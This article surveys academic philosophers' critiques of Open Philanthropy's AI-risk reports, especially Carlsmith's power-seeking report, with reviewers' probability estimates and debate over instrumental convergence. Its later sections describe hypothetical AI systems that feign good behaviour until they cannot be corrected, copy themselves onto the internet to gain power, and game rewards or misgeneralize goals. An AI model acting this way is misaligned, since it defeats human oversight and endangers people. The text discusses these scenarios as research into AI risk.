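# Academic philosophers' criticisms of philanthropy-funded reports on AI risk

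## The reports, their critics and the terms of the dispute

Open Philanthropy was an American grant-making foundation that, from 2020 onwards, published a series of long reports on artificial intelligence. Its researchers tried to estimate when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world economy, how fast that change might happen, and whether AI systems might take power from humanity. People who work on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, read and cited the reports widely. Some academic philosophers disputed both the reports' conclusions and the way the foundation had produced them. They have directed most of their criticism at a report by Joe Carlsmith, who is also a philosopher.

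The foundation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. Other donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice as much in 2025. The foundation also took credit for "jumpstarting" the field of AI safety from 2015, so the publisher of the reports was also a major funder of the work their conclusions would support.

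A team called Worldview Investigations produced the reports. Its job was to write down and test the beliefs that guided the foundation's choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from November 2025, Carlsmith recalls the team's agenda as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He also recalls that the team's standard of success was whether a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff could follow the reasoning, and then either accept it or point to where it went wrong. The model was GiveWell's public write-ups on anti-malarial bednets, which few people read in full but anyone can spot-check. This aim differs from contributing to a scholarly literature, and part of the later dispute is about whether it is an adequate substitute.

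### The forecasts

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra released a draft report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow at 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times its present rate. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody would be able to afford it. Scott Alexander explains the method plainly in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra used biology to estimate how much transformative AI would need, so the report is known as "biological anchors". Some of her anchors start from the computing capacity of a human brain; the largest is the total computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She spread 90% of her probability across these anchors and kept back 10% in case all of them were much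 too low, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report. She then projected when that much computation would become affordable, based on chip prices, better algorithms and rising budgets.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. She warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and did not yet represent the foundation's institutional view.

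Her colleague Tom Davidson thought these probabilities were high for such an extraordinary claim and checked whether economics ruled it out. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and compares several families of growth model. In one family, growth sped up for most of history because new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when richer societies began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output would buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and restart the loop. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain" and that stagnation is also highly plausible.

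Davidson's later report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), addressed "AI fast". He estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is raw computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He then simulated how quickly investment and AI's own contribution to research would close that gap. The median result was about three years, with a tenth of the simulations under ten months and a tenth over twelve years.

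Davidson adopted Cotra's distribution for the computation required, and Carlsmith drew on the foundation's other investigations for his view of when dangerous systems might arrive, so a mistake in Cotra's work could affect both of their reports. Most of Carlsmith's argument would not be affected, though, because it is about what happens once such systems exist, and he notes that it does not require them to appear by any particular date.

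### The vocabulary of the power-seeking report

The central text is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), hereafter the power-seeking report. It relies on a few terms that the critics also use.

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 65% in a claim is a little under twice as confident that it is true as that it is false. People can have credences about events that will happen at most once, with no past cases to count.

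An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The term might also cover a world in which people survive but have lost any say over what happens to them. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and admits that it is hard to define precisely. He points out that if the term meant any drastic fall in the expected value of the future, merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as a catastrophe.

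The systems at issue are *APS systems*, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They plan using a model of the world accurate enough to include what they could do with power over people. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because its planning does not extend beyond the board.

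*Misalignment* is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with an AI system's objectives. Carlsmith distinguishes it from incompetence by contrasting an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company and may be extremely competent. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned if its objective was to make money. Not all misalignment threatens the species. In another of Carlsmith's examples, faulty objectives make a system running an electricity grid cut off one of two towns during certain storms. People might die, but the system is not trying to gain control of anything.

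The link between faulty objectives and a struggle for control would be *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as power. Money, computing capacity and continued existence are useful whether one wants to cure cancer or collect stamps. Carlsmith infers that if an APS system misbehaves in pursuit of a bad objective, we should by default expect it to seek power in some circumstances too. As a small illustration, he cites an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The players learned to seize and lock down blocks and ramps, although the researchers rewarded them only for hiding and finding. Carlsmith grants that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the players did. The main philosophical dispute is now over whether the usefulness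 of power to a system is good reason to expect the system to seek it.

### Six premises and a product

With these terms in place, Carlsmith sets out six claims about the period up to 2070 and attaches a credence to each.

| Claim, by 2070 | Credence, given the claims above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
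| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

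Every credence after the first is conditional on all the earlier claims being true. The chance that everything happens is therefore P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2), and so on, where the vertical bar means "given". This rule holds however closely the claims are related. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is his estimate for a world in which earlier warnings have failed to prevent misaligned systems from doing damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. It is not his overall estimate, as of 2021, of the chance that AI will disempower everybody. Anyone who puts an overall estimate in that row counts the earlier doubts twice.

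The two credences of 40% lower the total most, and if both were 80% the result would be about 21%. In a 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith gives two main reasons to worry that alignment will be difficult. The first is that developers may reward a stand-in for what they want, such as human approval, which a capable system could obtain by deceiving or manipulating the people who give it. The second is that a system selected because it scores well on some measure may not have that measure as its goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, for example, but humans invented condoms to prevent pregnancy. In the power-seeking report, however, he thinks that ordinary testing would expose many problems before deployment, and that training hard against visible power-seeking might help considerably. He also expects damage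 on the scale of a trillion dollars to provoke a strong response, but is unsure whether it would be strong enough to prevent disempowerment.

Carlsmith attached many caveats to the total of about 5%. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He worried that people avoid giving any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise lowers the total. As a check, he condensed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he doubted that this proved much because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also regarded the total as a lower bound, because AI might seize power even if one of the six premises is false.

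In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new credences for the individual premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he revised. Critics who go through the argument step by step still use his 2021 numbers.

### The disputants

David Thorstad has been the most persistent critic. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Harvard, worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good with limited resources, and now teaches at Vanderbilt University. He studies bounded rationality, or how agents with limited time and information ought to think. J. Dmitri Gallow, of the University of Southern California, works on decision theory and causation. Christian Tarsney, who also worked at the Global Priorities Institute and later at the University of Texas at Austin, writes on ethics and decision-making under uncertainty.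 David Wallace, at the University of Pittsburgh, is a philosopher of physics with doctorates in both physics and philosophy. Ben Levinstein, at the University of Illinois, works in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief.

"Critic" fits some of them better than others. All but Gallow reviewed the power-seeking report at Open Philanthropy's request, and some of these reviewers gave higher estimates of the risk than Carlsmith did, while others gave lower ones. Davidson also thanks Levinstein for comments on the takeoff report.

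The other side does not consist of engineers either. Cotra studied computer science, but Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to the research organisation Forethought's profile, *Joe Carlsmith*. Davidson has a master's in physics and philosophy, according to Lawfare's profile, *Tom Davidson*. At the end of October 2025, Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. He acknowledged that a salary and shares from an AI company might distort his judgment, and said that he remained substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought was typical at Anthropic.

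The critics make three main objections. The first is that the premises are speculative, because the reports reason at length about systems that nobody had built and whose design nobody knew. Carlsmith partly accepted this, describing his scenario as "a very specific way things could go" and adding that such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. The second is that the probability estimates have no firm basis, since there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency and no accepted theory that would favour 40% over another careful person's 4%. Carlsmith's defence is that a rough figure is more informative than a phrase like "significant risk" and gives people something definite to disagree with. The third is that the reports bypassed pre-publication peer review, in which independent specialists, usually anonymous, advise a journal or press on whether to publish. Carlsmith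 conceded that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues, who were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it.

Each of these charges requires different knowledge. Philosophers are trained to ask whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or what a probability means when there are no cases to count. Judging whether a training method tends to produce systems with hidden objectives requires experience training such systems, or at least a close reading of work by people who have trained them. A philosopher with no background in machine learning might therefore be qualified to make one charge but not another. If that is a difficulty for Thorstad, it is also one for Carlsmith.

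## What the philosophers asked to review the power-seeking report said

In 2021, while the power-seeking report was still a draft, Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review it. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, two of them anonymous, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and added responses to some. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. Four of the twelve reviewers are academic philosophers: Thorstad, Tarsney, Wallace and Levinstein. The foundation asked for a probability at each step of the argument, so readers can see where each philosopher disagreed with Carlsmith and by how much.

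The foundation approached some reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed disagreements with the report, in one direction or the other. It also wanted to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It sent a note to the Global Priorities Institute, where Thorstad and Tarsney both worked, inviting reviews. One reader of the published reviews was surprised to find so few mainstream machine-learning researchers, and was told that the foundation would welcome more of them but had not prioritized learning how they in particular would react.

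### The questionnaire

Most reviewers filled in a standard form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. For each section of the report, they commented on the reasoning and then gave the section's premise a conditional probability, as Carlsmith had done. At the end they saw a list of Carlsmith's six credences, said whether any looked unreasonable, and gave their own overall probability. Open Philanthropy also asked permission to publish the answers, preferably under the reviewer's name.

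The foundation admitted that the claims were imprecise and said it wanted only "a loose sense" of what each reviewer thought. A footnote suggests a way to interpret the numbers. Suppose you could win $10,000 if Kanye West becomes the next president, or $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1. If you would choose the die, you think his chances are below 10%. This test works reasonably well for probabilities like 10% or 40%, but much less well for one in several million, because few people can tell whether they would prefer a bet on AI or a lottery ticket with those odds.

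The reviewers had also all read Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. He gave 80% to the premise that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems, and four of the eleven reviewers who scored that premise also gave exactly 80%. One of the four, Leopold Aschenbrenner, matched Carlsmith on the next two premises as well. They may simply have agreed with him, but treating the answers as twelve independent estimates would be a mistake.

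### The four philosophers, premise by premise

The table below uses the form's short labels for Carlsmith's six premises. The last row is the product of each person's probabilities for the second through sixth premises, which gives their implied probability of a catastrophe if APS systems become feasible by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Levinstein | Tarsney | Wallace | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
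| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 55% | 10% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 65% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 65% | 50% | 30% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 80% | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 80% | no answer | 98% |
| **Overall, as reported** | 5% | 12% | 3.5% | 2% | 0.00002% |
| **If APS systems are feasible** | 8% | 15% | 6% | 17% | 0.00003% |

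Wallace gave no figure for the final premise, so his 17% is strictly the chance of disempowerment. Using Carlsmith's 95% for that premise would lower it to 16%.

Three of the four totals are close to Carlsmith's. Tarsney's is about two-thirds of his, and Levinstein's is a little over double. Wallace's 2% is lower, but nearly all of the difference comes from the first premise, on timelines, to which Wallace gave 10% and Carlsmith 65%. With Carlsmith's figure for that premise, Wallace's total would be about 11%, twice Carlsmith's. Wallace doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070, but he was more worried than Carlsmith about what would happen if they did. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

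Thorstad's answers are of a different order. Multiplied together, they give

0.75 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 ≈ 0.00000022,

or about one chance in 4.5 million. Carlsmith's product, 0.0514, is roughly 230,000 times larger. Two premises account for most of this gap. On alignment difficulty Carlsmith's figure is 400 times Thorstad's (40% against 0.1%), and on disempowerment it is 80 times Thorstad's (40% against 0.5%). Together these make a factor of 32,000. The other four premises add a factor of only about seven, mostly because Thorstad thought strong incentives to build APS systems were unlikely. He was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that such systems would become feasible, and that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe if it happened.

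If Carlsmith's 40% replaced Thorstad's answers in those two places, the total would be about 0.7%. That is still well below Carlsmith's estimate but similar to the figures several other reviewers gave.

If the catastrophe killed eight billion people, a 5% chance of it would mean about 400 million expected deaths, while Thorstad's probability would mean fewer than 2,000. One reader reported having "guffawed" at Thorstad's number and told people to practise calibration, which means learning to give probabilities that match how often one is right. Another said that extremely low credences are fine in principle, since anyone who spreads their belief over millions of possibilities must give most of them tiny probabilities. This is correct, but it doesn't establish whether AI takeover should get a tiny probability.

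### The other reviewers

Nate Soares gave the highest estimate, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. He used Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise version of the argument and gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He and Carlsmith disagree most about the last premise, that misaligned systems would disempower humanity once people had deployed them, to which Carlsmith gave 20%.

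Soares thinks that the main obstacle to overpowering humanity is high-quality thinking. A system that understood protein folding well enough could, in his view, design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kill them all at once, and it could hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work. Carlsmith replied that such scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking ability. He also doubted that dangerous abilities would arrive suddenly. The first aeroplanes, for example, flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic.

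Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his six answers multiply to 44%. He attributed the difference to the multi-stage fallacy, the alleged error of underestimating the probability of each step in a long chain. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gave answers that multiply to 0.4%, but he wrote afterwards that he would have predicted a couple of per cent and that the long chain of premises might have biased him downwards. Thorstad's reported total, however, is exactly the product of his answers.

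An anonymous academic computer scientist came closest to Thorstad, with an overall estimate below 0.001%. This reviewer put the chance of disempowerment well below 1%, and the chance that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe well below 0.1%. The second answer is so odd that the foundation's summary of the reviews flags it as a possible misreading of the premise. Without that answer, the reviewer's other answers imply an overall estimate below 0.5%.

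### Where an AI's goals would come from

Wallace suspected that developers would learn how an APS system's goals and motivations work as they learned to build one. If so, Carlsmith's scenario is less likely, because it requires developers who can make a system plan extremely well without knowing what it is planning for. Wallace also doubted that anyone would teach such a system its goals by a method as crude as feeding it training data.

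The other anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, similarly suggested that developers might need better control over how AI systems make decisions before they could make the systems more capable.

Carlsmith replied to this line of thought in his exchange with Garfinkel, who had argued that people would have to reward increasingly terrible behaviour, over a long period, before training produced an AI that tried to conquer the world. Carlsmith was more concerned that people would reward good behaviour that came from bad reasoning, as when a system behaves well now so that it can get power later. Training would then strengthen the bad reasoning, and the developers would have a capable system whose goals they had misunderstood.

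Since 2021, AI companies have built agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and they still shape those agents' behaviour largely through training data and feedback. This makes Wallace's doubt about crude methods harder to defend. It is less clear whether these agents have the kind of stable goals that Carlsmith's argument depends on. Wallace put only modest weight on the objection. He gave alignment difficulty a probability of 30%, not far below Carlsmith's 40%.

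### Power given and power taken

Tarsney thought it plausible that, in the scenarios where AI systems disempower humanity, humans should have given them power but didn't. This could be true if, for example, the systems had experiences and interests of their own while people went on treating them as tools. Garfinkel similarly suggested that people might in effect enslave AI systems, or create systems with bad conscious experiences, so that an accidental loss of human control could turn out better than continued human rule. Carlsmith had already allowed that some AI systems might matter morally and that people might one day be right to hand over power on purpose, but his concern is with a transfer of power that nobody intended.

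This is an ethical question, which a philosopher can raise without knowing anything about machine learning. But lowering the final premise from 95% to Tarsney's 80% reduces the overall probability by only about a sixth. Tarsney's greater optimism about avoiding trillion-dollar failures has a larger effect.

Levinstein asked whether AI systems might gain power because people give it to them voluntarily. Carlsmith discussed this with Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that every military would hand control to similar AI systems that had behaved perfectly for years and then all turned out to be deceiving us. Carlsmith answered that he expected AI systems to take much of the power rather than receive it. A system might copy itself onto the internet, make money and improve its own abilities, and people might never act to stop it.

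With Garfinkel, however, he conceded that his definitions do not neatly cover gradual, voluntary handovers. People might trade away their power one reasonable bargain at a time and arrive at a world that most of them would have rejected. He also agreed that AI systems might "outgrow" human institutions without causing any damage. Such a handover could happen without satisfying the fourth premise, which requires over a trillion dollars of damage. Levinstein's point therefore gives some reason to think that the product of the six premises' probabilities is too low.

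### Aligned AIs against misaligned ones

Levinstein also wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, and to humans' advantages other than intelligence. Aschenbrenner, who put the total risk at 0.5%, made the fullest case for this kind of optimism. He argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad objectives, and that competition keeps them in check. His examples were Amazon and China, which he said had the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He expected other AI systems to restrain a rogue one similarly. If that failed, he argued, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips and missiles could destroy data centres.

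Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems need not protect people. Humans compete with each other constantly, and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have lost almost all control over their future. He asked Aschenbrenner to imagine several powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold each other in check indefinitely while humans lost the ability to compete with any of them.

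On this view, the outcome depends on whether people and the AI systems they control can keep up with the systems nobody controls. They might build aligned systems that are just as capable. Otherwise they would have to rely on other advantages, such as existing armies, control of the chip supply or narrow defensive AI, and Carlsmith called this "a temporary fix if it works at all". He added that most of the computation goes into training a system, so a rogue AI that already exists might not need many chips to be dangerous. People also could not count on having aligned systems to use against misaligned ones, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, all the developers will be building misaligned ones.

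Aschenbrenner is right that a rogue AI would not face today's world unchanged. The reply assumes that systems which plan strategically will outperform narrower tools at defence as well as attack, an assumption Carlsmith himself thought worth questioning. Levinstein did not think the omission made the report too pessimistic. He put the probability of disempowerment at 50%, higher than Carlsmith's 40%.

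### Thorstad's request for a positive argument

Thorstad wanted more clarity about what counts as agentic planning and how much of the world a system must understand to be strategically aware. He also asked for more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

The complaint about clarity was fair. Carlsmith and Garfinkel discussed the meaning of "planning" over several rounds without settling it, and Garfinkel thought they still had not understood each other. Garfinkel took a planner to be something that makes better decisions when it has longer to think, like a chess player working through possible moves. Carlsmith used the word more loosely, for a system that chooses what to do partly by predicting the effects of its actions.

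Garfinkel also shared Thorstad's main doubt, and called instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. He accepted that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan would involve harmful ways of getting power. But he could easily imagine a competent AI that had faulty objectives but didn't seek power at all. Suppose developers train a system to avoid both violence and fire exits, but the training environment has only one fire exit. The system might learn to avoid violence everywhere, but to avoid only that particular fire exit. In new buildings it would then wrongly use the fire exits, but it would still harm nobody.

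Carlsmith called this a useful example. He agreed that when the fault is a missing rule about doors, it is much less clear why the system would have any reason to seek power, and said he needed to be clearer about this. Garfinkel also pointed out that people who spend their days playing video games make plans and understand what power is, but don't try to take over anything. Levinstein similarly observed that humans aren't especially power-seeking. Carlsmith replied that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He thought the hard part would be building a system that is equally unthreatening but far better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

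Carlsmith's positive case was roughly that training gives a system an objective that power would help it achieve, such as learning as much science as possible. The system then works out that its developers will correct it if it acts on this objective too early, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Carlsmith admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story". He also said that if power-seeking is not a natural failure for such systems, "things are really looking up". So he and Thorstad agree that a great deal depends on instrumental convergence but disagree about how likely it is.

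None of this explains a figure as low as 0.1%. Garfinkel had much the same objection as Thorstad, set it out in detail, and still gave alignment difficulty 15%, which is 150 times higher. If a report fails to give a good argument for a claim, readers should go back to whatever they believed before reading it. To arrive at 0.1%, they need either a reason to expect that preventing power-seeking will be easy or a prior conviction that the claim is extremely improbable. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) later examined the leading defences of instrumental convergence and argued that none establishes a version strong enough for the argument. Even if Thorstad is right, the argument's conclusion could still be fairly likely.

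His 0.5% for disempowerment is also hard to defend. It applies only if the earlier premises have come true, and by his own figures the chance of that is about one in 22,000. If they did come true, he would have learned that his earlier confidence about AI was badly mistaken, so it seems odd to remain 99.5% confident that disempowerment would not follow.

### Does a reviewer's field predict the estimate?

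The four philosophers' estimates don't cluster at the low end, although we might expect them to if philosophers were unusually sceptical. The highest is more than 500,000 times the lowest. The median of the four is about 2.8%, against about 5.5% for the other eight reviewers, whose estimates run from below 0.001% to 77%. Without Thorstad, the philosophers' estimates all fall between 2% and 12%.

Technical experience does not predict the reviewers' estimates any better. Soares gave 77%, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave 9%, the software engineer gave 2%, and the computer scientist gave less than 0.001%. Reviewers from different fields also raised some of the same objections. The software engineer shared one of Wallace's, and Garfinkel shared Thorstad's.

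Four people are far too few to show that field makes no difference. If one philosopher in twenty held a view like Thorstad's, a random sample of four would include exactly one such person about 17% of the time. If half held it, the figure would be 25%. Finding one person with his view among four would therefore be weak evidence about how common it is, even if the sample had been random.

The reviewers were not a random sample. The foundation sought out some because it expected them to disagree with the report, which would tend to widen the spread of estimates, and drew others from an institute whose staff already took existential risk seriously. The reviewers also answered at different times. Aschenbrenner's answers reflect his views in July 2021, while Eli Lifland's, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022), appeared over a year later. The reviews show that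 a philosopher can read the whole report closely and reach a higher or lower estimate than its author, but not what philosophers in general would say. Because hardly any machine-learning researchers took part, the reviews also don't show whether that group would answer differently.

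## Does it follow from the usefulness of power that AI would seize it?

Thorstad objects that Carlsmith and others show that power would be useful to an AI system, then conclude too quickly that the system would try to get it. When he reviewed the power-seeking report in 2021, he asked for a better argument that AI systems would want power. He returned to the point in a series of blog posts in 2023 and at length in his 2026 paper.

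### What Carlsmith claimed

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is more careful than the claim that every intelligent system seeks power. He coins the term "PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. A system is *fully* PS-aligned if faulty objectives would not lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend in any physically possible situation. It is *practically* PS-aligned if this never happens in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith's thesis is that if an APS system already misbehaves because it is planning in pursuit of faulty objectives, then by default "we should expect it to be less-than-fully PS-aligned, too".

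Read literally, this claim means only that the system would seek power in some possible situation, which is also true of most people. Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment needs a stronger claim, because the premise concerns the situations that systems would meet after deployment.

He supported the thesis by arguing that power helps achieve objectives "almost by definition", and that a system which plans and understands its circumstances can notice this. He presented the thesis as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. For example, training might produce a system that never considers plans to grab power, even if it has other faults. He found this hard to picture, because the system would have to understand what power could do for its objectives and yet keep overlooking it. But he also said this part of the argument was one of the places where his abstractions were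 most likely to mislead.

### Useful, pursued, pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad starts from an older statement by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known advocates of instrumental convergence. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad thinks that this implication needs an argument of its own, and he separates three claims:

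- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is hard to deny. In his 2023 posts, Thorstad called it nearly trivial for sophisticated agents and pointed out that even toddlers and toads would be more likely to get what they want if they controlled more resources. The philosopher Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument still needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Thorstad grants the first claim but objects that Carlsmith mostly argued for it when his conclusion depends on the third.

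Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because agents must weigh many goals against each other. Money would help Thorstad get much of what he wants, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow gave a different example in 2023. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway.

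Gallow and Thorstad hold back for different reasons in these two examples. Gallow doesn't try to get rich because it would take too much sacrifice, and presumably he would accept the money if it took none. Thorstad doesn't commit a robbery that would succeed, because it would harm other people. An AI system much more capable than Gallow might get rich easily and with little sacrifice, so his reason would not apply to it, but Thorstad's still would, provided the system cared about people.

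Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about degree. Thorstad gives his own hope of receiving a monthly salary as an example of pursuing power in a small way. Far fewer people seek great power in ways that seriously harm others, and almost nobody tries to gain total and permanent control over humanity. Most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it. Thorstad argues that supporting Carlsmith's conclusion requires showing that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain power.

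Carlsmith had anticipated the comparison with humans. In the 2021 report he noted that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On his account, people seek little power partly because of their circumstances. Their rivals are about as capable as they are, their time is limited, the law punishes many ways of getting ahead, and they take ethical constraints seriously.

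The cheque example answers Gallow well but Thorstad less well, because picking up the cheque harms nobody. The example would match the bank robbery only if the cheque belonged to somebody whom the loss would ruin, and then many people would leave it on the pavement. Carlsmith already lists ethical constraints among the things that hold people back, so the real disagreement is about whether AI systems would have any.

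Thorstad may also be asking for more than the argument needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a *wide range* of agents, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and his fifth adds up the effects of everything they do. Few people have tried to rule a country by force, but many countries have had dictators. Unlike a person, an AI system can also have many copies running at once, and Carlsmith notes in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) that these copies would mostly share the same faults.

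An AI system also would not have to start out wanting control of the world. It might want only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, although Carlsmith expects that any takeover would at some point involve systems that were aiming at it. A defender of the argument can therefore rely on a weaker claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as Thorstad words it, but still has to explain why at least some AI systems would lack the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank.

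### The argument from misalignment

The usual explanation is that these systems will be misaligned. People refrain from robbing banks because of their values, and a misaligned system has the wrong values. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment and attributes it to Carlsmith, to the philosopher Leonard Dung, and to a chapter by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. The first premise is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. The second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue things like power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. The conclusion is Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

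Thorstad replies that "misaligned" must mean something much stronger in the second step than in the first. Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Dung calls a model misaligned if its goals or values differ from those its designers intend. By these standards, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. Developers may well deploy many systems with flaws this small, but nobody should expect such flaws to lead those systems to overthrow humanity.

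The second step is believable only if the flaw is enormous. Thorstad describes two forms it could take. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system gives far too little weight to the badness of some kinds of human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, the system may well treat disempowerment as bad, but it values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. The first step then requires evidence that developers will deploy systems with flaws this large.

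Defenders usually point to problems that have already occurred in training. A common one is *reward mis-specification*, in which developers reward a flawed stand-in for what they want. Carlsmith had warned about this in his 2022 talk. When researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, it learned to put a bucket over its head. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024) describes a boat-racing game in which the developers rewarded points, and the system steered in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race.

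In *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns the wrong goal even though its reward is correct. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves. In a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers might not notice such faults in time, because they have trouble reading a system's goals from its inner workings, and a system with bad goals may have reason to hide them.

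Thorstad accepts that all of this will happen to some extent, but denies that there is good reason to expect it on a catastrophic scale. Many of the examples come from very simple systems, which received their goals as crude numerical rewards and knew nothing outside a game. Language models have learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge and are much better at working out what people mean. He draws here on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that agents built on language models make an existential catastrophe less likely.

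Thorstad illustrates the point with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it induces tumours in every living human so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with only this aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys and leaving the chests shut.

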